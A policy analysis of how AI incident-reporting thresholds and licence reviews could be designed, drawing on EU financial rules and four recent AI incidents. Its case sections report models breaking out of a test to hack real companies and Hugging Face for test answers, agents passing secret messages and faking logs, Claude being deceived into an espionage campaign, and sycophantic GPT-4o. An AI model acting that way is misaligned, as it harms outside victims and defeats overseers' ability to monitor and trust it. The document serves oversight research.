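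The overlap between criteria matters less for models that work inside one organisation. If a hospital uses a frontier model to schedule operations, a fault may last three days and affect 600 patients in one country, or spread to hospitals in five countries within an hour. Each criterion therefore adds some information, much as it does for a bank. A regulator could use the five criteria for specialised deployments and the merged version for mass-market chatbots, but it would need two sets of rules and a boundary between them.

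Ongoing harm is a harder problem. If the signs of psychosis or mania among ChatGPT users count as exposure to harm, they exceed the thresholds for people, countries and time every week. OpenAI would have to file either one report that never closes or a new, identical report each week. Gomez and colleagues propose that developers instead report abnormal rises above a baseline, as financial firms do with fraud losses. That seems right, but it requires an agreed baseline, and OpenAI and Anthropic currently measure different things under different names.

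### Too few incidents to set the numbers

Nobody knows whether 100,000 people is a better threshold than 20,000 or 2 million. The ESAs probably had only 15 payment incidents when they compared rules for DORA. Gomez and colleagues tested their flowchart on ten AI incidents, plus invented variations. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) points out that no standard method exists for assessing how severe an AI incident was, so even the existing records are hard to compare.

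The health rules show what a proper test could look like. In *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* (Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues, 2012), an investigator applied the two-of-four test to 175 past disease events, using only what people knew at the time. Three experts then judged with hindsight which events had been of international concern.

| Experts' judgement | Events | Reportable under the two-of-four test |
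|---|---|---|
| Of international concern | 46 | 44 (96%) |
| Not of international concern | 129 | 80 (62%) |

The test missed very little but produced nearly two false alarms for every correct report. On the vague questions, the investigator's early answer matched the experts' later one in only 50% of cases for seriousness and 58% for unusualness, compared with 81% for international spread and 96% for travel and trade restrictions. This favours criteria a developer can count, such as hours and countries, over words like "serious".

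However, the study doesn't show that two out of four was the right rule. The experts answered four similar questions, and an event counted as being of international concern if they agreed on at least two. The study therefore measured how well people can predict the answers early on, but it didn't test whether those answers identify the events that matter most.

Researchers could run a similar test for AI. Edelstein and colleagues calculated that they needed 160 events for reasonably precise results. The AI Incident Database, a public collection based largely on news reports, had more than 750 incidents in a 2024 review. But only 214 of those had labels under a standard classification of harm, so researchers would first have to find out how many people each incident exposed and how long it lasted. The choice of database would also affect the results. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*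 (2026) notes that some definitions of an AI incident include near misses, while others require actual harm.

A single cutoff has the same problem. California's legislators had just as few past catastrophes to learn from when they chose 50 people and $1 billion. A combined test with low thresholds would at least produce data quickly. Regulators could then adjust the thresholds after a year or two, especially if developers also had to keep records of incidents that fell below them.

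This reply works for the common, moderate incidents that would make up most of the reports, but it does little for the rare events that worry legislators most. Even ten years of reports about bad advice and faulty agents would provide very little evidence about where to set a threshold for a model that escapes its developer's control, so the standalone triggers for those events would still have to be based on judgement.

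## How would recent AI incidents be classified under each kind of test?

As far as anyone knows, a cutoff of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage would miss four of the best-known AI incidents of 2025 and 2026. The illustrative combined rule, under which an incident qualifies through a standalone trigger or by meeting two of five criteria, would probably cover all four, but mainly through its triggers. Counting criteria clearly changes the result for only one of them.

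The four cases can illustrate the tests but not validate them. They are prominent incidents of different kinds, not a random sample, and there is no agreement on which of them a regulator needed to know about. They also include no trivial incidents, so they can't show how many unnecessary reports a rule would produce.

### Claude models in real companies' systems

Between January and July 2026, four of Anthropic's Claude models broke into real organisations' computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test environment, which an outside partner had built, connected to the internet.

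Each of the seven test runs involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. In one incident, a model entered a company's database containing several hundred rows, copied user data and deleted records. In another, a model published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, and used it to get into a security firm's database. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems belonged to security firms that were checking new software. There is no public estimate of the losses, and it is unclear which countries the incidents affected.

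The victims had not noticed the incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company found three of them on 24 July, after searching 141,006 test runs. It did not find the fourth, which happened in January, until August. A much wider search of about 481 million transcripts then found no other cases as severe.

Anthropic had started looking because of a similar case at OpenAI. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an internal test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the answers to the test. Meta has since disclosed unauthorised access by its own models, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. The UK's AI Security Institute reported another case from its own tests,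 in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the testers in that case had given the model internet access on purpose.

### An espionage campaign that used Claude

In the second case, people deliberately used a model to attack others. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group deceived Claude about the purpose of the work, and Claude then carried out 80 to 90% of the operation independently, according to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

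The group tried to get into about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Qasim (2025) reported in *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* that the group succeeded at a small number of them. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and spent the next ten days mapping it and banning the accounts. The value of what the group stole is not publicly known.

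If one of the breached organisations was a bank in the EU, DORA's trigger for malicious access would have required it to report the break-in. But the bank would have seen only the attack on its own systems, and might not have known that an AI model was involved. Only Anthropic could see that the attacks on different organisations were part of one campaign.

### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it much too eager to please. In a post the following week, OpenAI wrote that the model had validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, and that this could be a risk to mental health. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April and took about a day to finish.

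About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week at the time, so the update reached more than 100,000 people in many countries. The number of people harmed is unknown. The results of OpenAI's automated tests and its trial with a small group of users had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

### A death in dispute

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged him. In November, OpenAI denied causing his death, arguing that he had suicidal thoughts long before he used ChatGPT, that he bypassed ChatGPT's safeguards, and that the chatbot urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

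The two sides disagree about what caused the death, but OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

### Three tests and four incidents

The table below treats every model involved as a frontier model and applies today's laws even to events that happened before they took effect. The EU column assumes the developer has signed the Code of Practice. Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which defines a critical safety incident in the same way as California and New York (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*).

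An asterisk marks a result that missing or disputed facts could plausibly change.

| Incident | 50 deaths or $1 billion | California, New York and Illinois | EU | Combined rule, counting criteria only | Combined rule with triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models in outside systems | No | No | Possibly* | Probably* | Yes |
| Espionage campaign | No* | No* | Probably* | Probably* | Yes |
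| GPT-4o update | No | No | No* | Yes* | Yes* |
| Disputed death | No | No | Yes, if the model contributed* | Unclear* | Yes, if there is reasonable suspicion* |

The espionage campaign has an asterisk in the first column because stolen secrets are hard to price. If the group took designs worth more than $1 billion, a cutoff based on losses might cover the theft, but one based on property damage might not.

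Whether the GPT-4o update would be reportable under the combined rule depends on what counts as an event. It would not be reportable if the rule's minimum level of harm excluded flattery that nobody acted on.

The results for counting criteria all come with caveats. Developers could probably fill many of the gaps from their own records, so the rule is not necessarily vague. But outsiders can't check whether a developer applied the test correctly unless the developer publishes more than OpenAI and Anthropic have so far.

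### How California's definition worked in practice

At a legislative hearing on 10 August 2026, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services testified that the Hugging Face hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to Mission Local. Constantin (2026) also reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the law did not cover the Anthropic and Meta cases.

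Nobody was injured in the hack, so it could only have qualified as deception. Arnold and Llerena checked it against the three conditions for that type of incident:

- **Deception:** This was possible, but in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing.
- **No test designed to provoke it:** This was arguably met, because OpenAI was testing hacking skills and had not planned for an attack on a real company.
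- **Increased catastrophic risk:** This was the hardest to establish, because the hack caused limited financial harm and was far removed from mass casualties.

The evidence of deception has since become stronger. In late August, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an investigation of the hack. According to Mission Local, it found that the AI agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. This makes it much easier to show that the first condition is met, but the third is still in doubt.

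Arnold and Llerena object that a developer may need to investigate an incident to learn whether it meets these conditions, even though reports are meant to reveal such information. This seems right, and the Claude cases support it. In July, Anthropic considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment (their tendency to behave as intended). By September, it had concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, though it found no attempt to conceal evidence.

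A rule that depends on a model's motives could therefore have led to different classifications in July and September. It was already clear on 24 July whether a model had entered an outside system.

The incidents have also changed the politics of reporting. OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53, which the company had opposed. In September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules, reviving parts of the bill he vetoed in 2024 (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). In November, Ziosi and 12 co-authors argued in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that California must ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

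### Which part of the combined rule does the work?

Both intrusion cases qualify under the trigger for a model acting without permission inside a real outside system. This is not strong evidence for the rule, because the trigger describes almost exactly what the Claude models did, and anyone writing a rule after an incident can make it cover that incident.

That trigger is also ambiguous about whose permission counts. In the espionage case, Claude had permission from the people instructing it but not from the organisations it attacked. The trigger covers the campaign only if "permission" means permission from the owner of the attacked system. That is the sensible reading, but a real rule would have to state it.

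Without the triggers, the Claude cases are much harder to classify:

| Criterion | Claude models in outside systems |
|---|---|
| More than 100,000 people exposed | Probably not |
| More than 24 hours to containment | Unknown: some runs lasted longer, but that includes time before the models did any harm |
| Two or more countries | Unknown |
| Losses of more than $1 million | Unknown |
| Same flaw in another deployment | Met: several Claude models behaved recklessly |

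The incidents clearly meet only the last criterion, so they would need to meet one more. They could be combined under a rule like DORA's on recurring incidents, because all four had the same apparent cause, a misconfigured test environment from the same partner, and the January incident came less than six months before the next, in April. Counted as one event, they would have lasted for months, easily exceeding the 24-hour limit. The illustrative rule has no such provision, so a developer could treat each incident separately and might not have to report any of them.

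The espionage campaign meets the containment criterion, since Anthropic took more than a day to stop it. It probably also affected organisations in two countries, but Anthropic did not name the ones that the group breached. The 30 organisations around the world that the group tried to get into were not necessarily all affected.

Counting criteria makes the clearest difference for the GPT-4o update, which meets the criteria for exposure, countries and containment but doesn't meet any trigger. However, these three criteria overlap for mass-market chatbots. Under the merged version, which has a single criterion for reach, the update would meet that one and probably no other. It would then be reportable only if another model had the same flaw or the losses exceeded $1 million. Many chatbots flatter their users to some extent, so another model might have the same flaw, but someone would have to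 decide how similar the flattery must be to count.

Suppose instead that an update had made ChatGPT unpleasantly curt for four days. It would have reached as many people in as many countries, so the counts would be identical. None of these three criteria measures what the model does to its users, which is what separates a nuisance from a danger. A list of relevant harms could exclude the curt update, but the classification would then depend in large part on that list.

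Counting criteria gives no clear answer for the disputed death. The conversations went on for months, which could meet the containment criterion. A second criterion would be met if another model's safeguards also weakened in long conversations. It seems wrong for the classification of a teenager's death to depend on how another model behaves, and the trigger for a person's death removes that dependence.

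The triggers alone would therefore cover three of the four incidents, and counting would add only the GPT-4o update. This is partly because famous incidents usually have one dramatic feature, such as a death or a break-in, that can be written into a trigger. Like most of DORA's major incidents, ordinary AI failures may have no such feature, but few people hear about them. A regulator would need a random sample from developers' internal records to find out how often they do.

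### Do the added incidents deserve a regulator's attention?

Arnold and Llerena argue that reporting should depend on how much an incident would change the government's or the public's understanding of risk. They suggest covering information that is unexpected, indicates advanced capabilities in areas such as biology and hacking, or shows a failure of safety or security.

The Claude incidents meet all of these conditions. They also show why a regulator should not rely on victims to report incidents. An authority that had known about the January incident at the time could have warned other developers to check their test environments, possibly months before the Hugging Face hack. But a reporting rule alone would not have made this possible, because Anthropic did not know about the incident until August. For such a rule to help, developers also need to monitor their models.

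There is also a continuing risk. When Anthropic simulated the situation, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about how far these results apply to the real world, but a regulator with these results could reasonably ask what the company was doing to reduce the 30% rate in the newer models.

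The espionage campaign deserves attention for similar reasons, but fast reporting matters more here. The same group could have targeted other organisations, and it could have used other developers' models next. A public report two months after the campaign was useful for research but late for anyone trying to stop a similar attack.

The case for reporting the GPT-4o update is weaker. Users complained publicly within days, and OpenAI quickly withdrew the update, then explained what its tests had missed. A regulator would have learned little more from a confidential report than from the news. But OpenAI chose to publish that explanation, and another company might not have. The update also showed that a developer's standard tests can miss a problem that affects hundreds of millions of people. A short, non-urgent report seems justified.

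A regulator would also learn fairly little from a report on a single disputed death, because the report could not establish what role the model had played. A series of such reports would be more useful, since it could show that safeguards fail in the same way in different products. Developers may hesitate to report a death while they are defending themselves in court. The European Commission has tried to address this by clarifying that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

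### Which incidents reached an authority?

None of the four incidents is known to have led to a formal report under an AI law, though authorities heard about at least two of them.

*EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* reports that a Commission official told reporters on 31 July 2026 that both companies had informed the Commission of their hacking incidents before the incidents became public. Anthropic may have done so without filing a serious incident report under Article 55 of the AI Act. If the Code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches applied, Anthropic's first report was due on 29 July, five days after it found the three incidents.

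It is also disputed whether the Act applies to models that break out of a test, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) noted in October. The AI Office nonetheless sent its first formal requests for information to AI developers on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce these rules, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient, as Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports, citing Euronews.

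Anthropic also wrote that it had coordinated with authorities over the espionage campaign, but did not cite a legal duty to do so. No frontier AI law required a report on the GPT-4o update when it happened, because the EU's rules for general-purpose models began to apply only in August 2025 and California's in January 2026. The AI Act as adopted gave developers until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, so this transition period could also have covered the disputed death.

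OpenAI's reporting record shows how uncertain the EU threshold is. The company disclosed the Hugging Face hack to the AI Office, and Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that the Act required it to report the hack. But Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the Act required a report that OpenAI filed, most likely on the same hack. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI filed no formal report on another security incident, known as "RubyGems". Euractiv adds that the Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before a developer has to report it.

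## Should the test for reporting also trigger a licence review?

The test for reporting probably should not also trigger a licence review, at least not at the same threshold. In EU finance, a report on a major incident can lead a supervisor to look more closely at a firm. A penalty requires a breach of the rules, and a bank can lose its licence only on grounds set out in a separate law. Supervisors in India and Singapore restricted banks after repeated ICT outages, not after a single incident.

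### What a report leads to in finance

The European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs) wanted classification to have consequences. Their 2023 consultation paper lists "informing or triggering supervisory actions" among the aims of the rules, including measures against the firm concerned. But classifying an incident as major is not a finding of fault. The ESAs write in their 2025 review that a complex digital sector cannot avoid incidents entirely.

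EU law separates three steps:

| Step | What sets it off | What the supervisor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback (DORA, Article 22) | A report on a major incident | Share information on similar threats, discuss the firm's remedies and ways to protect other firms |
| Penalties and remedial measures (DORA, Article 50) | A breach of DORA | Order the firm to stop a practice, impose financial measures, name the firm publicly |
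| Withdrawal of a bank's authorisation (Capital Requirements Directive, Article 18) | One of the grounds listed in the directive | End the bank's right to operate as a bank |

Suppose a supplier's faulty update takes down a system at two banks for three hours, and the incident is major for both. One bank had tested the system every year, as DORA requires for systems that support critical functions, but the other had not tested it for three years. Both banks send the same kind of report, but only the second has breached the testing requirement. Its supervisor could penalise it for that breach even if the outage had never happened.

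An incident can still lead to a breach later if the firm leaves a known cause in place, because Article 17 of DORA requires firms to find and address root causes so that incidents do not happen again. When supervisors set a penalty, they must consider, where relevant, whether the firm was negligent, what others lost, whether it had breached the rules before and how well it cooperated. Counting cooperation gives firms a reason to report candidly.

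Withdrawing a licence is a much bigger step. The EU (2013) allows it only if a bank:

- has not used its authorisation within 12 months, has given it up, or has done no business for more than six months
- obtained it through false statements or other irregular means
- no longer meets the conditions for authorisation
- no longer meets certain prudential requirements, such as those on capital, or can no longer be relied on to meet its obligations to creditors
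- has committed one of the breaches listed in Article 67(1) of the directive
- falls under another ground in national law

Another ground covers certain investment businesses that have shrunk below a size threshold. A major ICT incident is not among the grounds. It could matter indirectly, for example if a bank's systems were so unreliable that the bank no longer met the conditions for its authorisation, but the supervisor would have to establish that separately.

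### Banks that faced restrictions over ICT failures

The clearest case is from India, where the central bank barred Kotak Mahindra Bank in April 2024 from taking on new customers online and from issuing new credit cards. The Reserve Bank of India's *Supervisory Action against Kotak Mahindra Bank Limited under Section 35A* (2024) mentions a service disruption nine days earlier, but only as the latest of many in two years. The central bank had found serious deficiencies in Kotak's ICT in two consecutive yearly examinations, issued plans to correct them, and judged Kotak's response "inadequate, incorrect or not sustained".

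Existing customers kept their accounts and cards. The Reserve Bank of India lifted the restrictions within a year, after the bank made repairs and an external auditor checked them. The Week's *Kotak Bank barred from onboarding customers online issuing fresh credit cards* (2024) reports that HDFC Bank had faced similar limits from December 2020 to March 2022, also after repeated outages.

Singapore's regulator treated DBS, the country's largest bank, similarly. After repeated and prolonged disruptions in 2023, it barred DBS from acquiring new businesses for six months and made it pause non-essential ICT changes (Malay Mail, 2023). DBS also had to keep its branches and cash machines, presumably so that customers had an alternative when the app failed. DBS said afterwards that the pause had helped it focus on the gaps in its technology (DBS, 2024). The regulator let the pause end in April 2024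 but kept an extra capital requirement it had imposed a year earlier (Ang, 2024).

None of these banks lost its licence. The regulators limited the banks' growth and changes to their systems, which suited the problem because new customers and new software put more load on systems that were already failing.

Two Lithuanian cases are less informative. Mano bankas paid a €90,000 fine after an inspection found weaknesses in its ICT risk management and outsourcing, according to Ecovis' *RegRally Insights* (2026). The payment firm AlphaPay lost its licence in 2026, after a suspension and a failure to comply with remediation orders. But it was also insolvent, and it is unclear whether ICT failures played any part in the decision, although Ecovis mentions ICT among the things a payment firm must keep in order.

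### What proposals for frontier AI would do

A licence is a permission that a company needs to operate and that the state can suspend or revoke. The laws in California, New York and Illinois do not create one. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes them as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

In 2023, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a framework for licensing developers of advanced models. One condition of a licence was a programme for reporting adverse incidents, but the framework did not define an incident or make one a ground for revoking a licence.

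The American proposals of 2026 would instead let the government stop a particular model:

- **House bill, July:** the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Ted Lieu, the bill's sponsor, wants to prevent "catastrophic harm".
- **Senate draft, September:** the government could block unsafe models, and AI companies would have a duty of care, as reported by Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.
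- **Anthropic's draft, October:** the government could act only against imminent, catastrophic risks, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* gives the threshold as 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), safety advocates objected that Anthropic's draft bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and the company promised to revise it.

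The figures resemble California's, but they describe the harm at risk, so the government could act before anyone died. A high cutoff is also easier to defend for stopping a model than for requiring a report, because stopping a model is much more disruptive. The word "imminent" may be a bigger obstacle than the cutoff. If thieves steal a model that could help them build a weapon in six months, the risk is enormous but arguably not imminent.

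Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but a serious incident report does not automatically trigger such a request.

### The cost of being wrong

Suppose a report takes 20 hours of work at €60 an hour, or €1,200. A payment firm that earns €50,000 a day would lose €700,000 in a two-week suspension, even if all of its customers came back. An authority that wants to keep the expected cost of mistakes low should act when

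```
p > C / (C + M)
```

where *p* is the probability that action is warranted, *C* is the cost of acting needlessly, and *M* is the cost of failing to act when it was warranted.

A threshold that suits reporting will rarely suit suspension. Suppose, using invented amounts, that a missed report costs €60,000 because other firms suffer the same fault without warning. A report is then worth requiring once there is a 2% chance that it matters. If failing to suspend an unsafe firm costs €1 million, suspension makes sense only when the chance that the firm is unsafe is above 41%.

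For frontier AI, failing to act could cost far more. If *M* is €100 million, the suspension is worthwhile at a probability of just 0.7%. This is a good argument for emergency powers, but it depends heavily on *M*, which nobody can measure. With a large enough *M*, the formula would justify stopping a model after almost any incident, so an authority would need a specific reason to expect a catastrophe, such as evidence that the model can help build weapons.

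A heavy sanction also affects what firms report, because they classify their own incidents. A bank that could plausibly count either 400,000 or 600,000 customers as users of its app has little reason to dispute the number if the only consequence is a report that costs €1,200. It will probably ask its lawyers which figure it can defend if it could lose its licence. Firms may also investigate less. Anthropic found its models' break-ins by searching old test runs, and a company that expected a suspension would have less reason to search.

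Penalties for failing to report would counteract this only if authorities could find the unreported incidents, which is difficult. The strength of the effect is unknown because DORA has no automatic licence review, so its data cannot show how firms would respond to one.

### 282 reviews a month

EU financial firms reported an average of 282 major incidents a month in 2025. If each led to a licence review that took 200 hours, supervisors would need 56,400 hours a month, or about 400 full-time staff.

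The EU could hire 400 people, so the workload alone does not rule out automatic review, but most of the reviews would find little. Banks averaged 0.57 major incidents a year, so the average bank would face a review every 21 months. After the TARGET outage, supervisors would have reviewed the licences of banks across Europe because a storage component had failed in the central banks' payment system. About 80 of the 282 incidents each month came from failures at third parties. Some of those would justify a closer look, since a bank is responsible for how it manages its suppliers, but many would not.

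There are far fewer frontier AI developers than banks, so there would be fewer reviews in total. But mass-market chatbots would meet a broad combined test so often that their developers might always be under review. That would be continuous supervision, which may be a good idea but does not need an incident to trigger it.

### One threshold for both purposes

The main advantage of a single threshold for reporting and review is that every reportable incident opens a review, so an influential developer can't persuade officials to ignore an embarrassing one. The rule is also simple, and nobody has to argue about a second test.

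However, a combined test ties one of the most burdensome decisions, reviewing a licence, to the least burdensome, requiring a report. Lawmakers worried about needless reviews would be tempted to raise the threshold, and the authority would then lose the early reports on moderate incidents, which are the combined test's main benefit.

A milder version might work, in which an official reads every report and spends an hour deciding whether to go further. This would still ensure that no report goes unread, and developers would have much less to fear from filing one.

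### A broad test for reports and a narrow one for review

Under this design, a developer would report every incident that passes the combined test, but only a few kinds would trigger a licence review. These might include a death the model probably contributed to, the theft of model weights that could help someone build weapons, or a developer losing the ability to shut a model down.

The narrow test would have a considerable advantage over a single threshold, because the authority itself could apply it to facts the developer has already reported. The developer could still describe those facts favourably, but it could not avoid a review just by choosing a lower label.

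However, severe harm does not prove that a developer was careless, because skilled thieves may defeat even excellent security. A reckless company may also avoid incidents for years. A review should therefore start without presuming fault. A review also takes time, and under DORA's timetable the supervisor may not learn the root cause until more than a month after the incident. A government that needs to stop a model immediately would need a separate emergency power.

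A narrow test could also miss a company whose failures are frequent but individually modest. Kotak's outages might never have met it.

### Review after a pattern

The Indian and Singaporean cases support a third design, in which repeated incidents or a failure to fix a known cause triggers the review. Either is better evidence of poor management than a single incident. This design also gives the company a warning and a chance to fix the problem before a review. DORA already has a rule for combining recurring incidents, but it applies only to deciding whether they are reportable.

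A rule that opens a licence review when incidents recur can give a different result from one that requires a failure to fix their cause. Anthropic learned of its models' four break-ins only after the last one, so it had no chance to fix their shared cause in between. The first rule would have opened a review once the incidents came to light, but the second would have done so only if the problem had continued afterwards. Recurrence seems enough to justify a review, while a suspension should normally require a failure to fix the cause.

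A pattern rule has two weaknesses. Large developers will have more incidents because more people use their models, so the rule should count repeats of the same cause instead of total incidents. More seriously, a pattern takes time to emerge. India's central bank spent two years pressing Kotak to improve before it imposed restrictions. That delay is tolerable for a banking app, but waiting for a second incident would be indefensible if a model helped someone release a dangerous virus.

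The pattern rule and the narrow test therefore work better together. Repeated or unfixed failures would trigger most reviews, and a short list of grave events would trigger one immediately.

The authority would also need measures short of revocation. It could copy the Kotak restrictions and bar a developer from releasing a more capable model until an outside auditor had confirmed the repairs, while existing customers kept their service. That would help if the danger came from the developer's next release. If it came from a model already in use, the authority would have to restrict that model. If thieves had copied the weights, suspending the developer's licence would not stop them from using the copy.
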